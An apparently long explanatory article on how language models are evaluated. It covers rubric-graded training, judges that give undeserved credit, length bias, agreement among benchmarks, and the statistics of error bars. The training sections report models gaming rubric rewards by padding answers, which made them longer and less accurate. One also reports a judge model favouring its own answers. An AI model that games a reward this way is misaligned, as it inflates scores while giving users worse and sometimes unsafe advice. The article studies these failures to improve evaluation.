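Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They have the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

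In the same check, the untrained model scored 75% with the panel on medical questions when the rubric was in its prompt. During training under the weak judge, its score without the rubric never rose above 38%. Since the model could meet most criteria when shown them, much of what it learned in training may have been which criteria rubrics tend to include.

### How judges gave undeserved credit

Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 newly credited criteria. The team had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge had been wrong in each case, and sorted the descriptions into three types of similar frequency. The examples here are invented, based on the earlier question about paracetamol for a child:

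- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The criterion asks for the minimum time between doses and the reason for it. The answer gives only the time, and the judge marks the criterion as met.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The criterion asks for advice to call a doctor if the fever lasts. The answer is cautious in tone but never gives this advice, and the judge assumes that it was implied.
- **Loose matches (29%).** The criterion asks for the specific illness that aspirin can cause in children. The answer mentions side effects in general, and the judge accepts that.

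The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each type's share of the errors was nearly the same for both judges. Splitting bundled criteria, as Dixit and Hosseini recommend for HealthBench Professional, should reduce errors of the first type.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A stronger judge doesn't help if the rubric rewards the wrong things. A panel of three judges compared the medical model trained under the strong judge with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

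The judges without a rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. The table shows how the average ratings changed with training, on these prompts and on HealthBench:

| Quality | Medical test prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

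The trained model covered more of each question, but its answers to the medical test prompts were nearly three times as long (5,778 characters compared with 2,086). The science model trained under the strong judge did better, but won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

The judges without a rubric are also language models, and their instructions put long answers at a disadvantage. The judges rate factual correctness by the number of false claims. An answer with one or two gets a 5, and an answer with three or four gets a 3. If an answer triples in length and its claims stay equally reliable, one error becomes three and the rating falls by two points. The instructions also require the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Counting errors makes sense in medicine, where each one can do harm, but the lower rating doesn't show that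 individual claims became less reliable.

A study from September 2026 used different judges and instructions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on rubric scores in four subjects, with three runs in each. Two judges then compared the trained and untrained models without a rubric. This table shows how often each preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers:

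| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, both judges agreed with the Scale AI panel. In science, they disagreed with each other almost completely, apparently because only DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra detail to be worth the length. In writing, both strongly preferred the trained model. So training on rubrics doesn't always make answers worse, and one judge isn't enough to determine whether it has.

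The medical result also held on HealthBench Consensus, whose physician-written criteria the team hadn't used in training. The score fell from 54.1% to 26.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, but only from 78.0% to 69.8% with a judge from the same family as the training judge. It is therefore much clearer that the score fell than by how much.

### Presence and absence criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that an imbalance in the rubrics is the cause. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. The imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but can't foresee every way an answer could mislead. The planted errors in HealthBench answers showed this.

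The training results fit this explanation. By weight, the model met 27.6% of presence criteria before training and 42.5% after, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Among different checkpoints' answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria were usually longer (correlation 0.53) and contained somewhat more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was unrelated to how many presence criteria an answer met, so the extra false claims came mainly from answers making more claims overall.

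This evidence is correlational, and the team trained only one model in each setting. The smaller losses on HealthBench don't confirm the explanation either, although HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced. The team tested the same trained model there, and the judges without a rubric never saw HealthBench's criteria, so the balance of those criteria can't explain why these judges liked the trained model's answers better.

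In *Eat Your Precision* (October 2026), Ryu, Kim and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by changing the reward. They used the same starting model and medical data, and GPT-5.4 compared the answers using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions.

| Reward | Rubric score | Win rate against the untrained model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | | 2,432 |
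| Usual rubric score | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added, on necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric score combined with precision | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Giving absence criteria more weight barely helped, so the balance of weights can't be the whole problem. Heavier penalties still don't apply to faults that no criterion mentions.

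The reward in the last row deals with this by checking every sentence. Precision is the share of sentences that are both factually correct and needed to meet a criterion. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and the rubric score:

Reward = 2 × precision × rubric score ÷ (precision + rubric score)

An answer that scores 80% on the rubric but has 20% precision gets a reward of 0.32, while one with 60% on both gets 0.60. Padding now reduces the reward because it lowers precision.

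The 68% win rate probably overstates the benefit, because this reward favours the same qualities that the judge's instructions emphasise. Ryu and colleagues also tried different instructions for the judge, but they left out the model trained on the usual rubric score, so it is unclear whether that model's 3.1% win rate depended on the original wording.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* partly blames the practice of adding up scores across criteria, which lets points for easy extras make up for missing the most important advice. In one example, a trained model's answer ran for more than 2,000 characters before telling the user to call 911.

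The team kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how they counted toward the score. Sorting the criteria into a few groups, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met everything in it, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0% to 34.9%. Having the judge give one overall grade after reading the rubric raised it to 36.7%. A lower length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1%. Adding up the criteria seems to account for part of the damage in medicine, but even the better versions scored well below the untrained model's 54.1%.

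### Shorter answers in Health-SCORE

Rubric training can make answers shorter, as Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues at Optum AI reported in *Health-SCORE* (January 2026). They condensed physicians' criteria from HealthBench into 29 reusable ones and used them to train Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. For each prompt, a language model selected the relevant criteria, about 11 or 12 on average, and a judge's verdicts on them determined the reward.

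This training shortened answers from an average of 683 tokens to 364. Training directly on the physicians' rubrics shortened them to 425. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 34.5% on the physicians' rubrics for held-out conversations, compared with 27.8% for a model trained on a single general criterion about following instructions.

Unlike the rubrics in the Scale AI experiment, Health-SCORE has a criterion against long or redundant answers and another against inventing clinical information. All selected criteria count equally, so each is worth about 9% of the reward when it applies. Scale AI's rubrics averaged 26 criteria, so a single criterion would have much less influence. But this can't be the full explanation, since training on the physicians' rubrics shortened answers without the same general rule about length.

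The tasks probably mattered more. Health-SCORE focuses on work with health data, such as writing clinical notes, where unnecessary additions are often errors. In one example, the task was to turn a parent's account of a child's ear infection into a clinical note. The untrained model added examination findings the user hadn't mentioned, while the trained model wrote a much shorter note with only the reported facts. On the open medical questions in the Scale AI experiment, an extra paragraph was more likely to meet another criterion.

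Yang and colleagues also put the selected criteria in the model's prompt during training, so the model had the instruction to be brief before it answered. Scale AI's model had to learn the rubric's criteria from its rewards.

The amount of training also differed. Yang and colleagues used about 30 GPU-hours for all their training and evaluation, while a single main run at Scale AI took nearly 600 on newer chips. Less training could explain why answers didn't grow much, but not why they shrank to almost half their length. Model family is an unlikely explanation, because Qwen3-4B's medical answers became about four times as long in the September study.

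None of these experiments tested the differences one at a time, so the explanation remains uncertain. The answers were shorter, but it is less certain that they were better. Yang and colleagues warn that a short answer can still exploit a rubric, and they didn't have judges compare the answers without a rubric. As with the transfer from ComplexConstraints to AdvancedIF, the main evidence of improvement is a higher score on other rubrics. In this case, the training criteria also came from the same benchmark as the test.

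## Which behaviour each format rewards

In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the trained medical model beat the untrained one when the judges used a rubric and lost when they didn't. The following example, which uses one invented question and invented scores, shows how such reversals happen.

Someone wants to roast a frozen 5-kilogram turkey on Sunday and asks when to take it out and how to thaw it, as a numbered list. Three models reply:

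- **The short answer** has 200 characters: "1. Move the turkey to the fridge on Thursday morning, still in its wrapping. 2. Stand it on a tray on the lowest shelf, so that it can't drip on other food. 3. Roast it on Sunday, once no ice is left."
- **The complete answer** has 1,400 characters. It gives the same steps and adds the right fridge temperature, a way to finish the thawing in cold water, how long a thawed turkey keeps, and the temperature at which the roasted meat is safe (74 °C).
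- **The faulty answer** is identical to the complete one, except that it gives 54 °C instead of 74 °C.

The rubric has 20 points: 8 for allowing about three days, 4 for the tray on the lowest shelf, 3 for the fridge temperature, 3 for the cold-water method and 2 for how long the thawed bird keeps. It doesn't mention roasting, because the question was about thawing. A second version also subtracts 10 points for an unsafe roasting temperature.

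The win rates compare each of the three answers with a baseline answer of 800 characters. The judge prefers them to the baseline with probabilities of 35%, 68% and 66%, respectively. The length-controlled figures come from the AlpacaEval 2 formula, assuming a length effect (φ) of 1, a standard deviation of 600 characters and a prompt of average difficulty.

| Grading method | Short answer | Complete answer | Faulty answer |
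|---|---|---|---|
| Program (is it a numbered list?) | pass | pass | pass |
| Win rate | 35% | 68% | 66% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 54% | 50% | 48% |
| Rubric score, roasting temperature not listed | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| All criteria met, roasting temperature not listed | no | yes | yes |
| Rubric score, with the 10-point penalty | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| All criteria met, with the penalty | no | yes | no |

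The program can't separate the answers, because all three are numbered lists.

Length control moves the short answer from last place to first. It would do so even if the judge rated the complete answer highly for its cold-water method, which could save Sunday lunch, rather than for its length.

The complete answer again scores far higher under the rubric, because three of the five criteria cover things the user didn't ask about. The extra text therefore earns points for its content, even though length control would discount it for its length.

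The faulty answer ties with the complete one unless the rubric lists the roasting temperature. The pairwise judge isn't limited to a list, so it could have caught the mistake, but it deducted only two points. A judge that recognized the unsafe temperature and penalized it heavily might have ranked the faulty answer last even without length control.

With the penalty, the faulty answer scores below the short one, but a deduction of less than 8 points would have left the faulty answer ahead. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher rule. An answer that contains any listed safety error earns nothing for that question, so the faulty answer would score 0%.

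Once the penalty is in place, the short answer and the faulty one both fail under the task pass rate, even though a cook could safely follow the short one. A model that always gave such short answers would have a task pass rate of 0% even if it never made a mistake.

### Do longer answers score higher?

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, using the official answers and marking criteria where the exam boards had published them.

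Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher. For each of the six judges, the median rank correlation between length and score within a question was between 0.60 and 0.74. But Sonnet and Luna had almost the same average score (87.5% and 86.8%), although Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230. Luna's scores also ranged from 79.0% to 93.4% depending on its reasoning effort, while the length of its answers hardly changed.

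According to Lin, among answers to the same question, those that cover more of what the examiners want are usually both longer and better. A wordier style adds length without adding this content, so it doesn't raise the score.

This is plausible, but the high correlation seems at odds with Sonnet's small lead. Every configuration answered every question, so Sonnet's average lead within a question was also only 0.7 points. Both results are possible because the correlation depends on the order of the scores and ignores the size of the gaps. If the longer answer wins by 2 points on three questions and loses by 6 on a fourth, it wins most questions but has no average advantage. The study is also small, with only two model families, and it used no human markers.

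Zhao and colleagues varied answer length by asking DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for a concise but complete, a plain or a detailed interpretation of 406 clinical cases. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,520. Scores rose by an average of 5.8 points per 1,000 characters, with estimates for each model on each of two types of case ranging from 4.2 to 7.9 points. These rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench, because the answers were in Chinese, where 1,000 characters hold much more text than in English.

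One study measures whether, among existing answers to the same question, the higher-scoring ones tend to be longer. This could be true even if length did not affect the judge's scores, since a good answer may need more room. The other study measures how a model's score changes when it is asked for more detail, which is closer to what a developer needs to know when a newly trained model has become wordier.

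Neither method isolates a judge's preference for padding. A model asked for more detail about thawing a turkey may add the cold-water method, which is useful information that deserves a higher score. Zhao and colleagues note that their estimate combines the instruction's effects on length and content. To measure the preference for padding alone, a researcher would have to lengthen an answer without adding information.

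Adjusting for length can still change a ranking. When Zhao and colleagues applied their average rate to ten models, the order stayed the same on cases built from real laboratory reports. On simpler written scenarios, Kimi-K3 overtook Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro for second place. Doubao had led 45.3% to 44.2%, but its answers were more than twice as long, and after the adjustment it trailed 40.7% to 45.6%.

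Length seems to affect grades more when the judge has no specific criteria to check. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and grade one another's answers from 0 to 5 on general qualities such as accuracy and completeness, without an answer key. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a grade 0.59 points higher and a rise of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. These figures control for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer, so they don't just reflect better models writing more. They are still correlations, and a model's longer answers may contain more useful information.

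Lin's other experiments suggest why an answer key could make a difference. On 12 of the exam questions, removing the marking criteria but keeping the official answer, where there was one, hardly changed how well the judges agreed. Also removing the official answer raised scores by 7.4 points and made the judges much less consistent. Lin didn't test whether the judges also began to favour longer answers, which would have been the most direct check.

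Human judges can favour longer answers too. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from four AI systems without knowing which system had written them. For all four systems, physicians preferred the system's answer more often than not for accuracy and completeness when it was the longer of the two. Their ratings of clinical usefulness depended less consistently on length.

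### Agreement among benchmarks and with people

If the formats reward different behaviour, their rankings should differ too. Liu, Liu and Cohan compared the scores of 23 models on several benchmarks with the models' positions in Chatbot Arena's style-controlled human ranking from April 2025. This table shows the rank correlations with that ranking. The last column repeats the calculation for the ten models that people ranked highest, using the scores printed in the paper.

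| Benchmark | All 23 models | Top ten models |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1, raw | 0.91 | 0.3 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1, style-controlled | 0.88 | 0.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.75 | 0.2 |

Surprisingly, IFEval (with loose checking) correlates best with visitors' votes, though it is the only one of these tests graded by program. This is probably because the 23 models range from very weak to strong, and a more capable model is usually better both at following instructions such as avoiding commas and at winning visitors' votes. The top ten models are much closer in capability, and among them none of the benchmarks correlates closely with the votes. With ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

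The top model also differs by benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B leads on IFEval, Gemini 1.5 Flash on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on style-controlled Arena-Hard. People preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to those three models.

All the benchmarks designed to measure human preferences agreed less well with Chatbot Arena than their creators had reported. Dubois and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Liu, Liu and Cohan think this is partly because the newer, stronger models are harder to rank. Correcting the votes for style also accounts for part of the drop, since the correlation with the uncorrected Arena ranking was 0.82. The three caution that Chatbot Arena isn't a gold standard, because its data collection is opaque and may be biased.

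Averaging each model's rank on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with its rank on IFEval raised the correlation from 0.75 to 0.93, which suggests that IFEval's programmatic checks and AlpacaEval's judge measure different strengths.

The comparison doesn't include any of the expert rubric benchmarks, and votes from the general public wouldn't be a good test of medical or legal answers. Feng and colleagues provide some evidence from specialists, having had physicians and three language models judge the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the physicians about the best system, but not about the order of the rest. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers. Combining the three judges didn't help (−0.07). With only four systems to rank, swapping one pair changes these figures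 a lot.

Model rankings can differ even when the format stays the same. Zhao and colleagues used rubrics for both the written scenarios and the laboratory reports, but the correlation between the two rankings of ten models was only 0.19, with a 95% interval from −0.51 to 0.73. So a difference between two benchmarks' rankings may come from their tasks as much as from how they are graded.

### What the scores leave out

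A high safety score means only that a model avoided most of the errors that somebody listed. The ten models in Zhao and colleagues' study averaged 95.5% on avoiding critical errors in the laboratory cases, but Zhao and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the models' answers safe for clinical use. A judge without a list can object to any error, but only if it has learned the right figure. When Farrow and colleagues had three judges grade medical answers with one general rubric, the judges differed greatly in how well they spotted false answers. They differed less as the rubrics became more specific. With a detailed rubric, the result therefore depends less on the judge's knowledge and more on how well the rubric's writer anticipated the errors.

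Tone is hard to measure in every format. A program can't assess it, and a pairwise verdict mixes it with everything else, so a rise in win rate could mean that a model has become friendlier or more accurate. A rubric can include a criterion for tone, but judges may not be able to apply it well. In Lin's study, the six configurations' essays scored within 4 points of one another, even with a detailed marking scheme. Either the essays were equally well written or the judges couldn't tell good prose from bad, and the study didn't use human markers to determine which.

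Unneeded content often doesn't lower a response's score unless the prompt sets a limit, a criterion forbids it or the scoring corrects for length. Telling a model to be brief doesn't fully solve the problem. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites a study in which models often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise, and the wordier answers were often less accurate.

None of these scores directly measures whether an answer helped the person who asked. Some of Zhao and colleagues' criteria required the model to state the relevant medical rule and name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. Models earned 16.5% of those points on average, compared with 36.6% for applying the rule to the patient. An answer could therefore lose points even if it reached the right conclusion. Zhao and colleagues defend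 the requirement because a named source lets a clinician check the advice. That is reasonable for clinicians, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know what the result means.

Chatbot Arena comes closer to measuring usefulness because its voters ask their own questions. But they can vote before trying the advice, so a voter who doesn't know the safe temperature for turkey would have no reason to mark down an answer that gets it wrong.

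## How large a gain must be to exceed the noise

Suppose a model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rises from 50% to 52% after training. The training may have improved the model, or the 805 prompts may happen to suit the new version. A reader can't tell which without knowing how much the scores vary by chance.

Most benchmark papers don't address how large a gain must be to exceed the noise. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from 2018 to 2024 and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that many of the differences reported in the other articles lack the analysis needed to support a strong claim, though this doesn't mean they are all noise.

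### The standard error of a score and of a difference

Count each prompt as 1 if the model wins and 0 if it loses. If the model wins with probability p, the variance of one result (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root:

Standard error of a score = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a 50% win rate on 805 prompts is √(0.25 ÷ 805), or 1.8 percentage points. This is the maximum for 805 prompts, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 50% and a judge that gives probabilities such as 0.6 produces less scatter than one that gives only 0 or 1. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, on either side.

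A gain involves two scores, each with its own error. If the two models answered different prompts, the variances would simply add up, and the interval on the difference would be 4.9 points either way. But both models normally answer the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. A paired comparison subtracts the results prompt by prompt, so the shared difficulty cancels out:

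Standard error of a difference = √((σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) ÷ n)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two models' results, and ρ is the correlation between them. If both variances are 0.25 and ρ is 0.5, the numerator is 0.25 again. The standard error is therefore 1.8 points, and the interval is 3.5 points either way.

With that correlation, the two models get the same result on about 75% of the prompts, so the comparison depends on the remaining 200 or so. A one-point gain means the new model wins eight more of those than the old one, for example 104 to 96. A fair coin tossed 200 times produces a gap at least that large between heads and tails more than half the time.

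A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable default. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired difference varied about as much as a single model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Scores from two versions of the same model may be more strongly correlated, and a correlation of 0.8 would shrink the interval to 2.2 points either way.

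Paired comparisons require each model's results on every prompt, because the correlation between two models' scores can't be calculated from their published averages. Miller argued for paired comparisons in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which later work often cites.

### How many prompts a one-point gain needs

If the true gain is exactly 3.5 points, chance will push the measured gain below 3.5 in half of all experiments. A developer planning an experiment therefore also needs to consider power, the probability of detecting a gain of a given size. For 80% power, the true gain must be 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach the threshold, and another 0.84 ensure that 80% of results land above it. Solving for the number of prompts gives:

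n = 2.8² × variance of the paired difference ÷ gain²

For a one-point gain, this is 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01², or 19,600 prompts. The number falls with the square of the gain, so a two-point gain needs 4,900 prompts and a five-point gain about 780. The software library in *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation in both directions. The next table assumes scores near 50% and a correlation of 0.5:

| Prompts | Standard error of one score | 95% interval on the difference | Gain detectable with 80% power |
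|---|---|---|---|
| 805 (AlpacaEval 2) | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 500 (Arena-Hard v0.1) | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 75 (ComplexConstraints) | 5.8 points | ±11.3 points | 16.2 points |

These figures are close to the worst case. Scores near 10% vary less, so 805 prompts would be enough to detect a gain of about three points there.

The 75 prompts of ComplexConstraints come with 1,559 criteria, and it is tempting to treat each criterion as a separate observation. For a criterion pass rate of 80%, that would give a standard error of only 1.0 point. But criteria on the same prompt aren't independent, as the restaurant schedule showed. A standard formula corrects for this:

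Effective number of criteria = total ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

In this formula, m is the number of criteria per prompt and r is the correlation between two criteria on the same prompt. The effective number of observations falls from 1,559 when r is 0 to 75, one per prompt, when r is 1, because the criteria on a prompt are then either all met or all missed. With 21 criteria per prompt and an r of 0.3, a value made up for illustration, the effective number is about 223 and the standard error is 2.7 points.

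The simplest remedy is to compute one score per prompt and then the standard error over those scores. Resampling whole prompts has the same effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with several paraphrases of the same question. This approach also applies to Arena-Hard's two verdicts per prompt.

### What an error bar covers

Four things can change a score by chance: the choice of prompts, the answers the model writes, the judge's verdicts on those answers, and the training seed. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

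A developer can reduce the noise from answers and verdicts by having each model answer every prompt K times, with a new verdict each time:

Variance of the average difference = (variance between prompts + variance between repeats ÷ K) ÷ n

Suppose the variance of 0.25 consists of 0.10 between prompts and 0.15 between repeats. Averaging over five answers per prompt would lower the variance to 0.13 and the standard error on 805 prompts from 1.8 to 1.3 points. Detecting a one-point gain would then take about 10,200 prompts instead of 19,600. Even unlimited repeats couldn't bring the standard error on 805 prompts below 1.1 points, because repeats don't reduce the variance between prompts.

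Averaging over repeated answers to each question can make much smaller gains detectable. Wang found that in paired comparisons, the variation between repeats was usually larger than the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points for statistical significance in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one. With pairing and averaging over many answers, 2 to 4 points were enough. Those answers were scored as right or wrong, and the relative sizes of the two kinds of variation may differ for open-ended prompts.

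Published error bars are usually computed from the scatter across prompts, with one answer and one verdict per prompt. They include the effects of both the choice of prompts and the randomness in answers and verdicts, because a lucky verdict on one prompt adds to the scatter, but they don't show how much each source contributes. Some papers instead run the whole benchmark several times and report the spread of the scores. That spread leaves out variation from the choice of prompts, because every run uses the same ones.

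Neither kind covers variation from the training seed, because a lucky seed can raise a model's results on many prompts at once. If changing the seed typically moves a score by one point, the 95% interval on the difference between two trained models grows from ±3.5 to ±4.4 points. Adding prompts cannot narrow it below ±2.8. To narrow it further, the developer has to train each model several times.

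Published standard errors may also be too small for other reasons. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Messing found in 2026 that the standard errors from typical evaluation procedures are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a published interval of ±3.5 points should be between ±5.8 and ±8.8 points.

### The same answers, judged ten times

Developers often try to remove the judge's randomness by fixing its version and setting its temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested whether this works. Ten models answered the prompts of MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1 once, and four judges then graded the same answers ten times each.

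The flip rate is the probability that two runs of the same judge give different verdicts on the same item. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, it was about 5% on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The judge changed its verdict at least once on about 13% of items, and on those items two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. On MT-Bench, where the judge grades answers separately, a flip is a change in which model has the higher grade, including a change to or from a tie.

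| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed | 14.7% |

Ayyagari suspects that verdicts flip because cloud services process many requests together, which can change rounding errors, but didn't test this. All four judges ran on one Google platform. The platform may have returned some stored verdicts instead of new ones, so the true flip rates could be higher.

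A flip rate of 5% has a modest effect on the final score. If each flip turns a win into a loss, the variance from the judge is half the flip rate, or 0.025 per prompt. This variance alone gives a standard error of about 0.7 points on Arena-Hard and 0.6 on AlpacaEval 2. The standard error of the difference between two models is 0.8 to 1.0 points, so regrading the same answers can produce or erase a one-point gain. For example, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and their order changed in four of Gemini's ten runs.

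Larger differences were consistent across runs. No model went from beating the baseline to losing to it, and each judge's top model stayed the same. With Gemini as the judge, the top three and top five always contained the same models. But with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

The choice of prompts affected the rankings more than the judge's inconsistency did. Ayyagari resampled the prompts to see how often the higher of two neighbouring models stayed ahead. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard and four of nine on AlpacaEval 2 kept their order in fewer than 95% of the samples. The counts were the same when Ayyagari averaged out the judge's noise. Across all judges, that noise added at most one such pair.

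Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five times and treats gaps below three points on Arena-Hard, or 0.2 on MT-Bench, as unsupported. Rerunning the judge costs little, but with Gemini's flip rate and a correlation of 0.5, five runs would narrow the interval on an Arena-Hard difference only from about ±4.4 to ±4.0 points. Generating new answers for each run would reduce the noise from both answers and verdicts.

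The paper also tests 15 expected rankings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in all ten runs with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run with every judge. Of the seven that failed, three failed because the judges disagreed with one another and two because a judge's preference changed between runs. In the other two, every judge consistently preferred the model expected to lose.

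The rankings come from how companies position their models, model generations, public leaderboards and Ayyagari's own expectations, so this isn't a replication rate for published results. An earlier version of the paper described 13 of the 15 rankings as published claims, but the current one corrects this. A newer model can also be worse on a benchmark than an older one. The test was also strict, because a single contrary run counted as a failure. Ten of the 15 rankings held when Ayyagari used the majority of each judge's runs.

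### Small samples and biased judges

Bootstrapping, which resamples the prompts, works well with hundreds of prompts but can fail with a few dozen. If two models get the same results on all of 20 prompts, every resample gives a difference of zero. The confidence interval then has no width, even though the models might differ on the next prompt.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. In its simulations, none of the bootstrap methods tested reached the intended 95% coverage on paired pass-or-fail results, even with 100 items. In one example, a small model sorted customer-support messages using eight different instructions. With samples of 20 messages, the ordinary bootstrap interval contained the true difference between two instructions only 88% of the time. Arawjo's free software, evalstats,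 selects a method based on the sample size and type of score.

If the judge is biased, adding prompts only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. Researchers often check that a judge agrees with people on a small sample and then run statistical tests on the judge's scores alone. In Arawjo's simulations with grades from 1 to 5, this practice produced false findings most often when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90 on common measures, a level researchers call "almost perfect".

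Agreement measures how closely the judge follows people across all answers, while a comparison of two models depends on a small difference in averages. A judge can rank answers almost exactly as people do and still grade one model slightly higher because its answers are longer. The fewer random errors the judge makes, the more easily a statistical test detects this small bias. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced false findings, but with a strong bias and a kappa of 0.81, about 37% of tests still found a difference where none existed, compared with 5% for a sound test.

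Arawjo also found a case in real data, in which six language models graded 860 essays that English learners wrote on four topics. The models' average grades agreed fairly well with those of trained raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66 in a sample of 30 essays per topic). A test on the models' grades found a difference between topics with a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The p-value for the raters' grades on all the essays was 0.47, which is no evidence of a difference.

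### Correcting the judge with human grades

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human grades to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose that two models answer 900 prompts. The judge grades all the answers, and people also grade the answers to 100 randomly chosen prompts:

| Grader | Prompts | Gain of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 800 without human grades | +4 points |
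| Judge | 100 with human grades | +5 points |
| People | the same 100 | +2 points |

On the 100 shared prompts, the judge overstates the gain by 3 points. The corrected gain is therefore 4 − 3, or 1 point.

The correction is uncertain because it rests on only 100 prompts. Suppose that, across prompts, the judge's difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 50 points, and the gap between the human and judge differences has a standard deviation of 30. The standard error is then √(50² ÷ 800 + 30² ÷ 100), or 3.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from −5.8 to +7.8. The judge's 800 grades alone would give an interval from +0.5 to +7.5, so a paper could report a significant gain that mostly reflects the judge's bias. The human grades alone, with a standard deviation of 50, would give an interval from −7.8 to +11.8.

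The version in evalstats also gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. Arawjo estimates how many human grades the combination is worth:

Effective number of human grades = L ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − L ÷ N))

L is the number of items with human grades, N is the total number of items, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human grades. With 30 human grades, 300 items and a ρ² of 0.4, the result is 47. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile when ρ² is about 0.4 or higher, and of little use when it is below 0.2. The human grades must be reliable, the sample must be random, and nobody may adjust the judge using the same items.

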